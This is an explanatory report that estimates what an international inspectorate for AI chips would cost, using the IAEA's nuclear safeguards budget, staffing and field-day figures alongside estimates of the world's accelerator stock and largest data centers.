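# What it would cost to account for the world's AI chips, compared with IAEA nuclear safeguards

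## What compute accountancy would check and what has to be paid for

Compute accountancy means recording where AI chips are and having an independent party check the record. Stronger forms also record what the chips do. Writers often compare it with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that countries do not use civilian nuclear programs to make weapons. The comparison helps with estimating costs because the IAEA runs inspections on a known budget, whereas nobody has yet run an international inspectorate for chips.

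Under nuclear safeguards, countries declare the type, quantity, location and purpose of their nuclear material, and the IAEA independently verifies those declarations, according to the agency's *Safeguards Basics*. Much of the work happens before inspectors arrive. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a "state system of accounting and control" measures what a country's facilities receive, produce, ship or lose, and compiles the report that goes to the IAEA. The agency checks such reports through inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and "locations outside facilities" (places that hold only small amounts of material), on a verification budget of under 200 million euros a year.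 The IAEA's stated objective is to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early, and it leaves punishment to others.

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Accelerators differ widely in computing power, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. An AI data center is a building or campus that holds accelerators in racks of servers, along with the network that links them and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts (MW).

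Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers that an inspector can count. Nuclear material in powder or solution has to be measured, and each measurement has some error.

### Why anyone wants the chips counted

The most immediate demand comes from US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced accelerators to China and a number of other countries. After export, a chip can still be resold, moved to another country or installed in someone else's cluster. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported advanced chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. In November, UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* cited a TechCrunch report that another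 rule was being prepared. That rule could require a license for chips bound for a foreign data center if the site can sell computing power to Chinese companies and has a capacity above roughly 750 H100s.

Some researchers have a larger use in mind, which is verifying international agreements to limit AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose that the US and China lead a group of states in capping the size of AI training runs. They treat verification as a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot check that its rivals do the same. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately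 pacing automated AI development. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, treats that request as a reason to build verification technology.

Compute accountancy would track chips rather than data or code, which anyone can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that computing hardware is physical, measurable and hard to hide at scale, and that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

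People worry about what a model can do, and MIRI's *Summary* of verification mechanisms calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for that. As algorithms improve, a given capability needs fewer chips, so an inspectorate would have to monitor ever smaller sites to detect it. Developers can also rent capacity in another jurisdiction. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects governments to resist, since even the location and size of a country's computing capacity can reveal strategically valuable information.

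As of early December 2026, no international body counts AI chips or inspects the data centers that hold them. The closest equivalent is a national agency, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls on AI chips and many other goods. Avellar and Grunewald judge that BIS would still lack the resources it needs even with the $450 million the administration has requested for it for fiscal year 2027. They want BIS to accredit private auditors, but no such scheme exists.

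The commitments governments and laboratories have made in 2026 fall well short of an inspectorate. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). On September 21, a group of 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification", but the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Six American companies have signed a voluntary White House accord and, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, but those auditors will monitor the safety of models, not count chips.

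### Three levels of assurance

The price of an inspectorate depends first on what it has to establish. Three claims need separating, because different work stands behind each of them:

- **Location:** declared chips are where the record puts them.
- **Completeness:** nobody holds a large stock of undeclared chips.
- **Use:** declared chips are not doing prohibited work.

The most familiar job is checking where the chips are. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the operator first sends an inventory with serial numbers and a rack map. Inspectors then visit, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, compare them with the records and photograph what they find. Reading labels is not enough. A 2026 US indictment alleges that the three men it charges, all affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers after the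 real servers had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works and to look for tampered labels, which adds time to each visit.

There are two cheaper ways to check location. Staff can walk a camera through the building while an auditor directs them over video, though someone could substitute a synthetic feed. Or a trusted server at a known place can send a message to a chip and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A slow reply proves little, and the method cannot locate chips in a warehouse or in transit because they are not switched on. The work of visiting sites grows with the number of sites, while timed replies, once the chips support them, cost little more for each extra site.

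Checking completeness requires different work, because inspectors cannot visit sites they don't know about. The IAEA's early safeguards relied on routine inspections of facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald give as one reason the agency missed Iraq's clandestine weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then adopted an approach that draws on a broad range of information about each state.

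For chips, the equivalent work is searching satellite images, electricity records and sales data, and listening to whistleblowers. How much of this work an inspectorate must do depends on the smallest stock of chips it has to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because that much cooling equipment looks odd on a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-meter container. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. With active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

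The thresholds now under discussion are far below that limit. The planned US licensing rule would start at about 750 H100s, and the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would monitor anything above 16, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's tabulation. No published method would currently let an inspectorate guarantee completeness at such levels, at any price. New chips would be easier to account for. Only a handful of firms make advanced accelerators and the memory that goes into them, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data center. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if this tracking had no gaps, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when a country joins. Much of the search would then be a one-time expense, and the yearly expense would shift to monitoring a few factories and their shipments.

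The nuclear comparison helps least with checking how chips are used. To make a bomb from safeguarded uranium, someone has to remove it or process it, and both leave traces in the accounts. A chip can do forbidden work without leaving its declared rack. Verifiers therefore need evidence about the computation itself, without seeing the operator's models, data or code, which are valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of such evidence: security features in the chip, taps on the network between chips, sensors that record quantities such as power draw, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they work. Baker and colleagues write that the first three will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

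MIRI describes a more concrete version, in which data centers log what their chips do and verifiers re-run a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust to see whether the results match. This takes computers as well as inspectors. Nobody knows yet what the full system would cost. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites experts whose views on hardware-based verification between states range from an optimistic estimate of two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that it is totally impossible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written jointly by Chinese and Western authors, still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity, with mutually acceptable arrangements yet to be found.

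### The costing formula

The unit of inspection work is the field day: one calendar day that one inspector spends on verification away from the office. The number of field days in a year is a plain multiplication:

> field days = sites × visits per site × inspectors per visit × days per visit

The yearly cost of the whole system then has five parts:

> yearly cost = (field days × cost of a field day) + headquarters analysis + site equipment + chip features + lost computing capacity

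Headquarters analysis covers the staff who compare declarations with sales records and satellite images. Site equipment means cameras, electronic seals and sensors. Chip features are the firmware or circuitry that lets a chip attest to its identity, location or workload with a cryptographically signed statement. Lost computing capacity, or verification overhead, is the share of a data center's output lost because chips stand idle during checks or run more slowly under monitoring.

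Assurance about location relies mainly on field days, assurance about completeness on headquarters analysis, and assurance about use on the last three parts. The parts also grow at different rates. Field days double when the number of sites doubles, but firmware costs nearly the same to write for a thousand chips as for a million. One-time purchases have to be spread over the years they last before they are added to the total.

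In the formula, "cost of a field day" means the inspector's salary, travel and direct support. Dividing the IAEA's whole verification budget by its field days gives a much higher figure, the all-in cost per field day, because it also includes headquarters, equipment and laboratories. A calculation that uses the all-in cost must leave out the separate lines for headquarters analysis and site equipment, or it will count those costs twice.

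### Who bears the cost at one data center

An imagined data center with 20,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 20 MW. If three inspectors visited twice a year for four days each time, they would spend 24 field days there a year, counting each inspector's days separately. The table divides the costs among four parties. The division for visits and chip features follows the roles that Avellar and Grunewald assign for export checks, and the rest is an assumption modeled on nuclear practice.

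| Cost | Inspectorate | National authority | Operator | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field days | Salaries and travel for 24 field days | Access permits and liaison | Staff who guide inspectors and open racks | None |
| Records and analysis | Comparing declarations with outside evidence | National chip registry and declarations | Inventory log and rack map | Production and shipment records |
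| Site equipment | Cameras, seals and sensors | None | Installation, space and power | None |
| Chip features | Testing whether they can be fooled | None | Installing updates and answering location requests | Firmware and the servers that time replies |
| Lost capacity | None | None | Idle or slower chips | None |

The burden on the operator is the hardest to estimate from outside. As an illustration, if monitoring reduced the site's capacity by 1%, the loss would equal 200 H100-equivalents sitting idle all year. Other burdens are smaller than they sound. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an authority could demand the return of a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, to prove that they are still in the country. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, in which about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, the imagined data center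 would already replace about 90 chips a year, so a handful of return requests would hardly disrupt it.

The chip maker's costs are spread across every chip it sells. For timed location checks, Avellar and Grunewald quote an estimate of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, so each data center's share is tiny. Features that verify how chips are used would need far more development.

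Only the costs in the inspectorate's column would appear in an international agency's budget. Nuclear safeguards work similarly, in that each country runs its own system for measuring material and compiling reports, and operators have to keep records and receive inspectors. A compute inspectorate's budget can fairly be compared with the IAEA's as long as both leave out these state and operator costs. But the comparison is a poor guide to the total cost, particularly for use assurance, where operators and chip makers may bear most of the expense.

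## Reading the IAEA's budget, staffing and workload

Besides running safeguards, the IAEA supports nuclear power, reactor safety, and the use of nuclear techniques in medicine and farming. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the agency's regular budget for 2026 at 442.1 million euros, nearly all of which comes from compulsory contributions by member states. Nuclear verification, the program that includes safeguards, receives 171.4 million euros of this for its running costs.

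| Part of the verification budget | Million euros, 2026 | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Three inspection divisions | 68.6 | Planning and carrying out inspections, evaluating each state |
| Instruments | 25.0 | Developing, supplying and maintaining inspection equipment |
| Information technology | 18.2 | Computer systems for safeguards |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | Department leadership and a share of the agency's common services |
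| Information analysis | 14.4 | Collecting and assessing information on states' nuclear activities |
| Laboratories | 12.6 | Testing nuclear and environmental samples |
| Concepts, planning and training | 9.5 | Inspection methods, quality control, courses for staff and states |
| Other verification | 3.2 | Extra tasks that states request and the agency's board approves |
| Special projects | 1.9 | Preparing for unusual new facilities, managing equipment over its lifetime |
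| **Total** | **171.4** | |

The IAEA calls everything in the table except management and other verification "safeguards implementation", which comes to 150.1 million euros.

The divisions that send out inspectors receive only 40% of the money. The other 60% pays for instruments, computers, analysis, laboratories and management. Multiplying the number of inspectors by their salaries would therefore greatly underestimate the cost of a compute inspectorate. A compute inspectorate would save on laboratories, because checking where chips are produces no samples to analyze, but it would still need computer systems and people to compare declarations with other evidence.

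The agency would like to spend more on verification than its regular budget allows. On top of the 171.4 million euros, the regular budget includes 1 million euros for capital investment in verification. The agency also lists 51.3 million euros of "unfunded" needs, of which 40.2 million is for running costs and 11.1 million for capital investment. How much of this it can spend depends on voluntary contributions from donors. With the unfunded needs included, the total is 223.7 million euros, so descriptions of the IAEA's verification budget as under 200 million euros a year fit only the regular budget.

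The IAEA relies on donors most heavily for capital investment, because its regular budget covers only about 8% of what it wants to invest in verification. A compute inspectorate funded the same way could reliably pay its inspectors but be unable to replace their equipment.

The IAEA's preliminary estimate of its running costs for 2027 is again 171.4 million euros. Its total needs fall to 214.2 million euros because the unfunded part is smaller. The draft budget update for 2027 keeps spending frozen, according to the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries. The EU (2026) said in May that it was prepared to support the draft.

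A new agency would also have to pay for services that the verification program gets from the rest of the IAEA. The IAEA spends 94.6 million euros on policy, management and administration, which includes legal services, internal audits and the upkeep of its headquarters. Verification accounts for about half of the rest of the operating budget. If half of the administrative spending is also attributed to verification, the regular cost of safeguards is about 219 million euros rather than 171 million. This calculation is illustrative, since legal and administrative work may not divide so evenly. But a compute inspectorate housed inside an existing organization would probably appear to cost less than an independent one doing the same work.

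### Inspectors, sites and visits

About 870 people work in the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, according to an IAEA Bulletin, and about 275 of them are inspectors who regularly travel to sites. The department therefore has about two other staff members for each inspector. These figures may be a few years old, because the Bulletin gives the number of sites under safeguards as more than 1,300, and the total has since passed 1,400.

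The newer count comes from the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2025. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 verification activities that year at more than 1,400 facilities and locations outside facilities (LOFs), according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language report on the statement. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the same number of activities and adds that the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025.

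These activities differ in purpose and length. On an ordinary inspection, inspectors check nuclear material against the records. On other visits, they confirm that a plant's layout matches its declared design. On a third kind of visit, called "complementary access", they look for undeclared nuclear activities.

The latest available figure for time in the field is from 2023, when inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at sites, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Dividing the rounded totals gives a picture of the average workload:

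- about 2 activities per site each year
- just under 5 field days per activity
- about 10 field days per site each year
- about 51 field days per inspector each year

The last ratio is surprisingly low. If an inspector works about 220 days a year, less than a quarter of those are field days. Inspectors also plan visits, write up the results and help evaluate whole countries. The true average may be lower, since staff outside the core group of 275 may have contributed some of the 14,000 days.

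The hypothetical data center with 20,000 H100-equivalents would need 24 field days a year, more than twice the average for a nuclear site. Each visit would take 12 field days, compared with just under 5 for the average IAEA activity, so the estimate may allow more field days than necessary. The extra days may be justified, though, because many nuclear sites hold very little material, while a data center of that size would hold chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

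### From the budget to unit costs

The simplest way to calculate unit costs is to divide the running costs of verification by each measure of workload:

> 171.4 million euros ÷ 1,400 sites ≈ 122,000 euros per site
>
> 171.4 million euros ÷ 3,000 activities ≈ 57,000 euros per activity
>
> 171.4 million euros ÷ 14,000 field days ≈ 12,000 euros per field day

These results are calculated from rounded inputs and are not official IAEA figures. The first two use a budget and workload from the same year, since verification received 171.4 million euros in both 2025 and 2026. The third divides that budget by the number of field days in 2023. The cost per field day is about 13,600 euros if inspectors now spend 10% fewer days in the field than they did then, and about 11,100 euros if they spend 10% more.

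With the 2024 count of just over 1,300 sites, the same budget comes to about 130,000 euros per site. The figure drops to 122,000 because the IAEA has the same money and more sites to cover, not because it has found a cheaper way to inspect. The drop may also be smaller than it looks, because "over 1,300" and "over 1,400" could describe totals that are close together.

The choice of budget matters more than the choice of year. In the table below, the workload stays the same and only the budget changes.

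| Budget used | Per site | Per activity | Per field day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection divisions only (68.6 million euros) | 49,000 | 23,000 | 4,900 |
| Safeguards implementation (150.1 million) | 107,000 | 50,000 | 10,700 |
| All regular running costs (171.4 million) | 122,000 | 57,000 | 12,200 |
| All stated needs (223.7 million) | 160,000 | 75,000 | 16,000 |

The third row gives the all-in cost per field day in its usual form. The last row better reflects what the IAEA thinks the work requires, but it includes money the agency may never receive and a year's capital investment, which is not a running cost.

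The costing formula for chips needs the narrower, direct cost of a field day. Two rough methods produce similar answers.

One way to estimate the cost of a field day is to divide the budget of the three inspection divisions by the number of field days, which gives 4,900 euros. This is probably too high, because those divisions also do a lot of office work, such as writing a yearly evaluation of every state.

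The other method starts from salaries. Staff costs make up 74% of the IAEA's regular operating budget. If the same share applies to verification, the average employee in the Department of Safeguards costs about 146,000 euros a year. At that average, the 275 inspectors cost about 40 million euros a year, or 2,900 euros per field day. Even if inspectors used the whole agency's regular travel budget of 18.2 million euros, travel would add 1,300 euros per field day, for a total of 4,200 euros.

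A reasonable estimate for the direct cost of a nuclear field day is therefore 4,000 to 5,000 euros. Flights and hotels make up about a tenth or less of the all-in cost, so stationing inspectors near large data centers might save them time but would save little money on flights.

The imagined data center's 24 field days a year would cost 120,000 euros at 5,000 euros per day, or about 293,000 euros at the all-in rate of 12,200 euros per day. The higher figure includes the data center's share of spending on analysts, equipment, computer systems and management.

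The cost per field day transfers to chips better than the other two unit costs. Using the cost per site would assume that an average data center needs as much attention as an average nuclear site, and nothing supports that assumption. A field day takes a similar amount of a skilled person's time in both cases. But using the cost per field day still assumes the IAEA's ratio of inspectors to other staff, which might be wrong for chips.

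The IAEA's budget uses an exchange rate of one dollar to the euro as a bookkeeping convention, so comparing these figures with estimates in dollars requires a market rate.

### Why the averages mislead

The 1,400 sites include both facilities, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and the much smaller LOFs, so the average of 122,000 euros a year per site will be too low for facilities and too high for LOFs. If half of the sites were LOFs and they took up a tenth of the budget, each LOF would cost about 24,000 euros a year and each facility about 220,000. These shares are invented to show how far both could be from the average.

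Many countries have little or no nuclear material and can sign a "small quantities protocol" that simplifies safeguards. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) shows that 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had such a protocol in mid-2025. The IAEA can therefore concentrate its inspectors in fewer than half of the countries it covers.

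Within those countries, the agency concentrates on the material and equipment that would bring a state closest to a bomb. For a growing number of states, it plans this work by what it calls acquisition path analysis:

1. Analysts work out the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, whether by diverting declared material, misusing a declared facility or building a secret one.
2. They estimate how long each route would take. A route of two years or less counts as near term, and one of five years or more as long term.
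3. They set higher detection goals for short routes and for those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.)
4. They choose the inspections and other measures that will meet those goals, and look for ways to combine several checks in one visit.

By mid-2025, the IAEA had used the latest version of this method to write or update plans for 45 states. The new plans changed what inspectors focused on, but the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost every state. The agency had designed the method to work within its existing resources.

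A compute inspectorate could not copy this ranking directly. Natural uranium needs much more processing than separated plutonium before it can be used in a bomb, so nuclear inspectors have a physical reason to treat them differently. An H100 is the same chip in a small data center as in a large one, so compute inspectors would have to set priorities mainly by the size of a cluster, how its chips are connected and who controls it. Many small sites might also add up to a large stock, which would make it harder to ignore the equivalent of LOFs.

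The IAEA's budget for special projects gives an idea of what a demanding facility can cost. It pays for preparations at a Japanese plant that will make reactor fuel containing plutonium, and at Finnish and Swedish facilities that will seal used fuel in containers and bury it. It also pays for a project to manage safeguards equipment. The total for 2026 is 1.9 million euros, as much as the IAEA spends in a year on 15 average sites. Even if only half of that goes to the new facilities, they cost more than seven average sites, and most of the inspection work is still to come.

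Large AI data centers may need a similar period of preparation. Before the first routine visit, inspectors would want to study the layout, agree on where to put equipment and learn how the operator records its chips. This would add a one-time expense at each site that yearly averages hide, and the total would be largest while companies are building many new sites.

Iran is also an expensive case, but the work there depends heavily on politics. The IAEA has a separate office for verification in Iran within one of its three inspection divisions. That division's budget is 29.3 million euros, about 50% more than either of the others, but it also covers many other states. The agency stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026, according to its June statement (IAEA, 2026).

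The division already had its budget for the year when the visits stopped, and an inspectorate cannot quickly dismiss specialists it may need again. If the agency spends the same amount in 2026 but makes fewer visits, the average cost per visit will rise even though no inspection has become more expensive. An agency that inspected AI data centers in only a few countries would be especially exposed to this, since one government's refusal could leave much of its staff without sites to visit.

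### How much assurance the money buys

Unit costs also don't show how much inspectors can conclude from their work. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 and, according to El Balad, concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To conclude this, the agency must be satisfied that declared material is where it should be and that the state has no undeclared material or activities.

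Another 63 states had given the IAEA the same wider legal powers, but the agency could vouch only for their declared material, because it had not finished checking for undeclared material and activities. Even with wider powers, the agency has to collect and assess enough information about a country before it can draw the stronger conclusion.

In the terms used for chips, the IAEA's budget provides assurance about declared stocks in most countries, and about completeness, meaning that no stocks are hidden, in fewer than half. The figure of 122,000 euros per site is not the cost of knowing that no country has a hidden stock, because inspections are only part of how the agency looks for undeclared activities. Much of the rest happens at headquarters. The 14.4 million euros for information analysis pays for some of this work, and the inspection divisions do more of it when they evaluate each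 state.

Checking that declarations are complete would probably take a larger share of a compute inspectorate's budget than of the IAEA's. The IAEA has had decades to learn about each country's nuclear industry, and many countries have little of one. A new agency would have to start with millions of chips that companies have already sold and, in some cases, moved.

### Work that others pay for

The IAEA gets a good deal of expert help that does not appear in its regular budget. Many governments run Member State Support Programmes, which develop methods and equipment for the agency. When the IAEA estimated how quickly a state could build and use a hidden nuclear plant, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped with the technical details.

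Laboratories outside the IAEA also analyze some of its samples. The number of samples rose by about 11% between 2020–2021 and 2022–2023. The IAEA expects the number of analyses to keep growing and plans to meet the demand partly by getting more help from these outside laboratories. A budget based only on the IAEA's own laboratory costs would leave out their work.

The largest costs outside the IAEA's budget probably fall on national authorities and operators, who do the measuring and record-keeping. The agency expects to recover only about 1.5 million euros under safeguards agreements in 2026, so there is little sign that either side reimburses the other for these costs.

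Operators can also incur costs when they design a plant. Cameras and detectors need a suitable position, a power supply and a data connection, which are easier to provide before construction than afterwards. The IAEA therefore works with governments on "safeguards by design", which means planning for inspection while a facility's design can still be changed. Massimo Aparo, the head of the Department of Safeguards, named closer work with industry and regulators on such designs as one of the main areas of progress since 2022, according to Xinhua.

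There is less time for this with AI data centers, because companies are building them now and no inspectorate exists to tell them what it will need. If governments later agree on monitoring inside the server racks, operators may have to install the equipment in data centers that are already running.

A compute inspectorate could not count on the same free help, at least in its early years. Most of the relevant experts work for chip makers, cloud companies and AI laboratories, which the inspectorate would also have to inspect. It could accept their help with equipment and methods, but it would need enough specialists of its own to check the work.

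### The countries where the IAEA does least

The IAEA's budget does not pay for full coverage of the world's nuclear industry. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all of their nuclear material. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) instead have voluntary offer agreements, under which they offer a list of facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect.

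For 2024, the IAEA concluded only that nuclear material in the selected facilities in these five states had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it from safeguards as its agreement allowed. The agency does not try to show that all of the five states' nuclear material is in peaceful use, since they openly have nuclear weapons.

This arrangement keeps the IAEA's costs down. The 1,400 sites exclude any facility in the five states that its government has not offered or the agency has not selected. As an illustration, if full coverage added 500 sites at the average cost, the verification budget would rise by about 61 million euros a year, or more than a third. Large military facilities would probably cost much more than the average to inspect.

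AI compute is concentrated in the United States and China, two of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. An agreement to limit AI training would have to cover those two countries above all, so inspectors would do most of their work where the IAEA has the least access. The agency's averages come mainly from countries that have accepted much more inspection.

A voluntary offer agreement for chips would be cheap to run but would not achieve much. Each government could offer a few commercial data centers for inspection and leave out its military and most advanced sites. Inspectors might then confirm every chip they were allowed to see without learning whether either country was keeping to the agreement. If a government could also withdraw a data center from inspection, as the five states can withdraw nuclear material, it could use the chips there for prohibited work without breaking the inspection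 rules.

Full access would cost more, for reasons that the IAEA's figures cannot reflect well. Both governments would want to protect military and commercial secrets, and they might insist on escorts, restricted routes through buildings and long negotiations over equipment. Each of these would lengthen visits or require more agency staff. The estimate of 4,000 to 5,000 euros per field day may still hold, but each site could need many more field days than the IAEA's average of 10.

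## Counting the chips and choosing which sites to cover

Nobody keeps a register of the world's accelerators, so any count of them is an estimate. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that works mainly from company accounts, satellite images and building permits. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at that point if the delay was three months, or about 12 million if it was six.

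Those totals are now a year old, but Epoch's data on individual sites allow a rough update. Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, which is the capacity that supplies the computing hardware and excludes cooling. The five largest hold 4.85 million H100-equivalents on 4.4 GW. If the other 94 hold 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the whole list comes to about 16 million. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covers 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, so:

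> 16 million ÷ 0.46 ≈ 35 million H100-equivalents

This could be well off. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for its coverage runs from 30% to 79%, which would put the world total between 20 million and 53 million. Growth rates give a similar answer. In May, Epoch thought spending plans pointed to a two- to threefold increase in computing capacity in 2026, which would raise it from 12–16 million H100-equivalents to 24–48 million. The two methods aren't fully independent, since Epoch calculates its coverage from its own estimate of chip sales. The calculations below use 35 million.

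Inspectors would count chips, not H100-equivalents, and there seems to be no published world total in chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Neither figure includes sales to China or other companies' accelerators. Newer chips count as more H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7, for example, equals about 2.3 H100s. If the average chip now in operation equals two H100s, the world has about 17.5 million chips in operation. An average of 1.5 would mean 23 million, and 2.5 would mean 14 million.

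### How analysts get from revenue to chips

Chip makers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI works backwards from the company's accounts:

1. It starts with Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025.
2. It removes a few percent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models using what Nvidia has told investors.
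3. It divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For the H100 and the similar H200 in 2024, the range is $25,000 to $32,000.
4. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic.

The weakest part of Epoch's estimate is the price per chip. Its method puts Hopper revenue outside China at about $126 billion, which implies 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each but 5 million at $25,000. Huang's statement is a rare check on the results. Epoch's model produces 4.3 million Hopper chips, slightly above his 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% below his 3 million.

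Less data is available for other makers. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch infers the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and from an estimate of what each one costs to make. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the figures for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least certain. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate.

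Errors of that size are too large for an inspectorate to rely on comparing the sum of every country's declarations with estimated sales. One percent of 35 million H100-equivalents is 350,000, enough to fill a very large data center. The inspectorate would need the chipmakers' own shipment records, with serial numbers.

The H100-equivalent also has limits, because it measures theoretical speed. An H200 counts as roughly the same as an H100, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, which helps with many tasks.

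### Shipments, growth and service life

Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. If cumulative sales reached 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, about 13 million of those were sold in 2025. Sales were still accelerating as the year ended. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic of shipments by maker, puts fourth-quarter shipments at 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. The total is 4.5 million, which is a rate of 18 million a year even without further growth.

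Over a longer period, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If the stock triples in a year, two-thirds of the compute on a chip register at the end of that year will have been added during it.

Retirements matter much less for now. Epoch thinks an accelerator typically lasts between three and six years. If the world's compute grows 3.3 times a year, chips more than four years old would make up under 1% of it. Their share of the chip count would be higher, since older chips are less powerful, and an inspector needs about as long to check an old chip as a new one. If growth stopped and chips lasted five years, about a fifth of them would leave the register each year, and inspectors would need some proof that the owners had scrapped them rather than moved them.

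### Where the chips are

No one seems to have counted the world's data centers that hold large numbers of AI chips. Most of Epoch's 99 sites will exceed about 100 megawatts (MW) when finished, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), although smaller sites outside the United States can qualify. Some may still be under construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* mentions a separate database of more than 500 past and present GPU clusters and supercomputers. Arnold's *AI data center build advances at full speed* (2026) counts construction at 831 data center sites of every kind. It seems likely that several hundred sites hold thousands of accelerators each, and that far more hold a few racks.

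The count also depends on how a "site" is defined. Epoch treats neighboring buildings, usually within about 10 kilometers of each other, as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a Google cluster around Omaha that includes Council Bluffs, across the state line in Iowa, whereas Epoch lists Omaha and Council Bluffs separately. An inspectorate's rules would have to define a site, because otherwise an operator could merge or split sites to reduce the number of visits.

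The largest sites are enormous. The shares in this table assume a world total of 35 million.

| Data center | Owner | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 4.2% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 | 2.9% |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 | 2.3% |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 2.2% |
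| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 2.2% |
| **Total** | | **4,851,000** | **4,419** | **13.9%** |

Site sizes fall quickly below these five. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, from June 2026, listed 34 sites as due to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. At least one has been delayed. QTS Cedar Rapids was due to have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November, but it is not among the five largest.

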